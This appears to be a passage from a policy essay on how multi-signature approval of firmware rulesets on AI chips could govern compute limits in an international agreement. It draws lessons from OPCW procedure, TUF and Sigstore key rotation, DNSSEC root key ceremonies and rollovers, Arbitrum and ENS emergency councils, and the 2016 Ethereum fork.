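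The parties could instead ask a secretariat to classify proposals, but some of them might dispute its decisions. When the OPCW's Executive Council voted down a draft recommendation to adopt Russia's proposals in 2019, the secretariat treated the vote as a recommendation to reject them and started the 90-day period for objections. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019) argued that declining to recommend adoption was not the same as recommending rejection, and that the secretariat had no authority to interpret the vote. Burundi's objection sent the proposals to the Conference anyway, so the disagreement did not affect the outcome.

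With chips, whoever assigned an update to a category could determine how many signatures it needed. If a secretariat's key marked an update as a minor repair, and the chip then required only three signatures, one official's mistake could let through a change that should have required unanimity.

### A single number that contains the bargain

Adding a chemical to a schedule leaves the convention's basic prohibition unchanged because, according to the OPCW text, the schedules do not define chemical weapons. Changing a compute limit, however, changes what the agreement prohibits.

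The table shows what happens if the parties change only the number in the invented agreement. It assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run lasts 116 days.

| Limit in FLOP | Chips needed to reach it | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1 | Stops most serious AI training |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | Restricts many companies and universities |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | Restricts the largest developers |
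| 10²⁸ | 1 million | Restricts only the very largest projects |
| 10³⁰ | 100 million | Restricts nobody in practice |

An update that changed the exponent from 26 to 30 would end the restriction without any party withdrawing from the agreement. Changing it to 22 instead would turn a limit on a few companies into something close to a general ban. Either update would alter the parties' obligations more than most formal amendments do, even though it changed only one parameter.

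The rules for counting operations can matter as much as the limit itself. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Suppose engineers propose, as a correction, that two 8-bit operations should count as one. The limit would still be 10²⁶ operations, but developers who train with 8-bit numbers could perform twice as many as before, while those who use 16-bit numbers would gain nothing.

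In American export controls, a definition that looked like an engineering detail determined whether Nvidia could keep selling AI chips to China, one of its largest markets. The rule of October 2022 covered AI chips only if they were fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data-exchange speed reduced to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the US government removed the data-speed condition.

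C could argue that its own proposal is technical because it preserves the original bargain. Algorithms have improved tenfold, so a limit of 10²⁵ would now allow models about as capable as those that 10²⁶ allowed at signature. A could reply that its companies invested on the basis of the numerical limit, and that the parties never promised to hold capabilities constant. Each party is describing a real part of what the agreement did, so more technical evidence would not settle whether the change is substantive.

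The parties could settle it when they sign by stating which of these they mean to keep fixed. They might let any three approvers lower the limit by up to a factor of three each year, to match the expected improvement in algorithms, but require unanimity for larger reductions and all increases. The limit could then fall ninefold in two years, to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is nearly what C wants.

The parties could still disagree about the rate. If algorithms in fact improved only twofold a year, three approvers using their full allowance would make the limit about five times stricter over four years, measured by the capabilities it permitted, even though each cut would qualify as routine maintenance.

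## Working systems that change code by several signatures

Several systems on the internet work more like the proposed chips than arms control treaties do. Once a set number of key holders approve a change, machines around the world apply it, whereas governments still have to carry out an arms control amendment after adopting it. The key holders have had to deal with lost keys, absent colleagues and emergencies, as the approvers of a chip agreement would.

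### Replacing the signers

The Update Framework (TUF), begun in 2009, is a specification for distributing software updates securely. A device that follows it stores a root file, which lists the trusted keys and the number of them that must sign. To replace a key holder or change the number required, the current holders issue a new root file. The device accepts the new file only if it has enough signatures under both the old rule and the new one. If the old file requires two signatures and the new file three, the new file needs signatures from at least two keys on the old list and at least three on the new list. A key on both lists counts towards both totals.

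The first requirement prevents outsiders from appointing themselves, and the second makes the new group prove that it can sign. Suppose the five governments in the invented agreement replace all their keys, and a clerk enters two of the new ones wrongly, so that only three work. A 4-of-5 chip that checked only for signatures from the old keys, as in Petrie and Aarne's basic program, would install the new list and then never accept another update. Under TUF's rule, the chip would reject the list because it lacked four valid signatures from the new keys, and would keep the old list.

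The table applies the TUF rule to several changes on a 4-of-5 chip.

| Change to the root file | Needed under the old rule | Needed under the new rule | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace E's lost key | Four of five | Four of five | A, B, C and D |
| Require all five signatures | Four of five | All five | All five together |
| Require only three | Four of five | Three of five | Any four |
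| Remove A and require all the rest | Four of five | All four | B, C, D and E |

The double check protects the parties from mistakes, but A can still be expelled. It also lets four governments lower the threshold to three, while raising it to five requires every government's agreement.

A device that has missed several changes must install each root file in order. A chip stored in a warehouse while the parties changed their keys three times would need all three files. Root files also expire, which limits how long an attacker can keep a device on an old one by withholding its replacement. TUF lets each application decide what to do after a file expires, but warns that errors during an update should not leave a device unable to recover. Under that standard, a chip could lock until it received a valid file but could not disable itself permanently.

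Recovery is much harder if attackers steal enough root keys to meet the threshold. The specification recommends replacing the keys by some means outside the update system, but describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible" because the attackers have probably already installed their own software. For AI chips, replacing the keys this way might require opening or replacing every device.

Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software, uses TUF with five key holders and a default threshold of three. When it started, the organisers planned for the holders to meet every four months to publish a new root file, according to CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021). Regular meetings would reveal lost devices and let new people take over. A 3-of-5 system still works after two keys are lost, but the holders need to discover those losses before they lose a third. The three-month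 rulesets that Aarne and Petrie suggest would have the same benefit, since each government would regularly have to show that its key still worked.

Old software may not work with a new file even if the file is correctly signed. Sigstore announced a new root file whose only change was the version of the specification it followed, and warned that releases of its Cosign tool from before 31 August 2023 would not work with it. Cosign's users could install a newer release. On a chip, the outdated software would be the program that checks updates, so the approvers would first have to send an update in the old format that added support for the new one.

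### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of servers. A security extension adds signatures so that resolvers, the computers that look up names, can check that the answers are genuine. The chain of signatures begins with a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI).

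The private key stays inside tamper-resistant hardware modules. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. Seven people also hold shares of a backup key, and five of them must combine their shares to restore the root key if the modules fail. None of these people may be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, which operates the second key used to sign the root.

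This quorum meets in a guarded room, unlike the one proposed for chips. A resolver receives a single signature, which doesn't show how many officers were present. The officers' smartcards all have the PIN 11223344, so the PIN adds almost nothing to the cards' physical protection. The arrangement works only if outsiders trust whoever runs the building. Both sites are in the United States, in California and Virginia, which China would find hard to accept in an AI agreement. If the keys were held in five capitals and each chip counted the signatures, no government would have to host the others' quorum.

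The officers usually meet four times a year, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists what they do at each meeting. Typically, they use the root key to sign three months' worth of the working keys that sign the root's records. These signatures expire, so if the meetings stopped, resolvers that check signatures would eventually reject the root's answers. The system needs people to keep signing even when nothing has changed, as does a chip with an expiring ruleset.

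In 2020 that became difficult twice. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony, a lock failed and the safe would not open. Kühne reports in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days. The ceremony took place four days late. IANA (2020) had worried that the officers might have to fly home before the work was finished and meet again at an unknown date.

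When the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling, four of them transferred their credentials to staff, who stood in for them at the April ceremony while they watched remotely. The group signed enough material for nine months instead of three. The operator had revised its rules to allow this, and it now stores signatures made far in advance until they are within 180 days of expiry.

The officers thus agreed within weeks to waive the rule that outsiders must hold the credentials. That was reasonable among people who all wanted the DNS to keep working, but a government is very unlikely to lend its key to a rival's staff. It might instead agree to sign several months of extensions in advance and leave them with a custodian. This would prevent an accidental lockdown, but the custodian could then release the extensions to keep an old ruleset in force after the approvers had replaced it.

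The operator can also deal with lost shares. It checks every year that each holder still has one, and the agenda for April 2024 included replacing two holders and reissuing the cards. A working module contains the backup key, so the operator can make new shares even if too few of the old ones survive. If approvers lose their private keys, a chip that stores only their public keys can't be used to recover them.

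### Changing the root key

DNS resolvers around the world store a copy of the public root key, so changing it resembles changing the approvers' keys on every chip covered by an AI agreement.

ICANN scheduled the first change for 11 October 2017, seven years after the key came into use. It postponed the change two weeks beforehand because network data suggested that some resolvers were not ready. An article in CircleID (2017) supported the delay because the data gave only a minimum estimate of how much might break, and the change was not urgent while the old key was still secure.

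ICANN evaluated the signals, consulted the technical community and made the change exactly a year late (ICANN, 2018). Four days later, it reported in *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) that there had been a few problems, which operators appeared to have fixed quickly, and that none came near the level of disruption at which the community had agreed to consider reversing the change.

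The second change took much longer than planned. Officers could not travel in 2020 and 2021, and ICANN abandoned a key generated in 2023 because the hardware modules were reaching the end of their life, according to a timeline on nog.fi. ICANN generated another in April 2024. That key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Many resolvers trust a new key automatically after observing it for 30 days. ICANN found that by July 2026 more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the 2024 key.

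The change took place on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN announced four days later that the change had finished as planned, although some systems had reportedly had problems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two cases. An administrator reported that servers running older software could no longer look up signed domains, which left emails undelivered. A user found that a router's firmware recognised only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke that key on 11 January 2027.

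ICANN took over 29 months to go from creating the new key to using it, 21 of them after publishing it. Gathering signatures would have taken a few days at most. An AI agreement could probably move faster, because the parties would have a register of chips and could check which keys each one held. But ICANN could wait for slow operators. If someone stole a government's signing key, the other parties would have to replace it quickly, and isolated data centres might not receive the new list in time.

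ICANN also settled beforehand how much disruption would justify a reversal. Parties to a chip agreement could do the same for a faulty ruleset. To reverse it, they could reissue the old rules under a higher version number, so that the chips would not reject the file as a return to older firmware. If they signed this file in advance, they could use it within minutes, but so could anyone who obtained a copy.

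### Emergency powers on blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many independently run computers maintain. Some blockchains also run programs, called contracts, that can hold large sums of money. If a contract has a flaw, a thief may empty it before its owners can organise a vote.

Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, deals with this risk by giving special powers to a security council. The council has 12 members elected by the Arbitrum DAO, the network's body of token holders (Arbitrum DAO, *Security Council*). Six seats come up for election every six months (Arbitrum Foundation, *AIP 6*, 2023). The DAO requires nine of 12 signatures for both ordinary and emergency actions by the council.

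Ordinary and emergency actions differ mainly in how long they are delayed. An ordinary action must go through several waiting periods before it takes effect. When newly elected members join the council, for example, the software imposes three days on Arbitrum, seven for the message to reach Ethereum and three more there. During those 13 days, users can inspect the change and withdraw their money if they object. An emergency action needs no waiting period because, as *Arbitrum Security Council Architecture* explains, a public delay would reveal the flaw to thieves before the council had repaired it.

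Nine people can therefore rewrite the network's main contracts before anyone has time to leave. According to *Security Council Members*, members must publish a report on what they did, but the report comes after the change.

Ordinary actions once needed only seven signatures. A voter quoted in *Constitutional AIP* supported raising the number to nine, calling the change "a robust safeguard against potential malicious upgrades". A higher threshold also means reaching more signers at short notice. Suppose each signer has a 95 per cent chance of being able to respond within an hour, independently of the others.

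| Rule | Enough signers respond within an hour | Lost keys that block every update | Stolen keys that give full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 97.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 5-of-5 | 77.4% | 1 | 5 |
| 7-of-12 | Over 99.9% | 6 | 7 |
| 9-of-12 | 99.8% | 4 | 9 |

The 9-of-12 rule is safer than 5-of-5 against both lost and stolen keys. A chip agreement could gain some of this protection without adding governments. Each of the five governments could keep three keys in different places, and the chip could accept any two as that government's signature. Under unanimity, the chance of reaching all five within the hour would rise from 77 to 96 per cent, and one lost key would no longer block every update. A government could still block an update by refusing to sign.

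The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, chose a much narrower emergency power. Few of its token holders vote, so an attacker might buy enough tokens to pass a proposal that empties its treasury. ENS DAO created a council that can cancel such proposals but cannot make or amend any. The DAO suggested requiring four of eight signatures, to keep coordination easy while limiting the risk from compromised signers.

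Attackers who controlled the council's keys could abuse even a power to cancel, by cancelling every proposal, including one to abolish the council. ENS DAO addressed this by allowing anyone to remove the council's power after two years, so members can't keep it by refusing to sign. Emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft lapse automatically too.

An AI agreement could let a small group cancel a new ruleset during the delay before it takes effect. The group could stop a faulty update but could not impose one of its own. Since an operator could block a cancellation message, the chip would have to hold back the update until it received a signed statement that nobody had cancelled it. The power to cancel would not help if a new training method made the existing limit too loose. Somebody would then need authority to tighten the limit quickly, as an Arbitrum-style council could.

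### The Ethereum fork of 2016

Ethereum itself has no council that can rewrite its record, so its users had to decide whether to do so in 2016, after an attack on The DAO, an investment fund run entirely by a program. The fund had raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in the program to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. The program did what its code specified, and the fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it.

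The attacker could not spend the money for several weeks because the program imposed a waiting period on withdrawals of this kind. Developers first proposed new software that would freeze the funds. They dropped the plan within days, after researchers found that it would let attackers flood the network at almost no cost. The developers then proposed changing the record to move the ether to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim it.

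Supporters regarded this as returning stolen money. Opponents said that Ethereum's value lay in the promise that nobody could undo a transaction, and that breaking it for one large fund would lead to more exceptions. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, 87 per cent favoured the change, but the voters held only about 5 per cent of all ether.

On 20 July most of the network adopted the new software. A minority kept running the old version, which became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had held ether before this split, known as a fork, now held coins on both networks.

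The waiting period gave the community time to respond, but its deadline encouraged a hasty first repair. The split also suggests that a rule holds only as long as the people running the machines are willing to keep it, since enough of them agreed on an exception to make the altered record the main one.

Chips would make a split of this kind much harder. Ethereum's dissenters could keep running the old software without anyone's signature, but on a chip that requires three of five signatures, A and B would be stuck once the old ruleset expired, because they would need a third signature to replace it.

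The threshold also limits the approvers' ability to issue conflicting rulesets. If an update needs k of n signatures, any two groups large enough to sign one have at least 2k − n members in common. For two conflicting files to be approved, at least one government would have to sign both on a 3-of-5 chip, and at least three would on a 4-of-5 chip. A threshold above one half prevents two separate camps from each taking control of the chips. If two signatures were enough, A and B could approve one ruleset while C and D approved another.

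Both currencies can keep some value after a fork, but a compute limit loses most of its purpose if A and B leave it.

### Signers with a common purpose

The people who sign in these systems mostly want them to succeed. Arbitrum asks council members to put the network's interests first, and the voters can replace those who don't. The root key's officers do not decide policy. ICANN chose when to change the key, and the officers take part in the ceremonies and vouch that the staff followed the procedure. Their record is good evidence that a quorum can manage a key for 16 years, but weak evidence that a quorum can settle a dispute. In the invented agreement, however, A might refuse to sign because the new limit would work as intended.

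Collusion would also work differently among states. Arbitrum draws its members from different organisations and countries so that no employer or government can easily control nine of the 12. Five states could protect their keys far better than 12 individuals can, but each could order its official to sign, and allies could privately agree to act together. The chips could not distinguish an update signed by such a coalition from any other validly signed update.

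The users of these systems can also leave. Someone who distrusts Arbitrum's council can move money elsewhere, and a network operator whose resolver rejects the new root key can install it by hand or turn off the signature check. People may accept a powerful emergency council because they can easily leave, so its popularity is weak evidence of whether states would accept one.

A 13-day delay would give B time to consult its lawyers or finish a short training run, but not to replace its restricted chips. For B to have a real exit, its chips would need a set of rules to revert to, such as the permanent baseline in the flexHEG reports.
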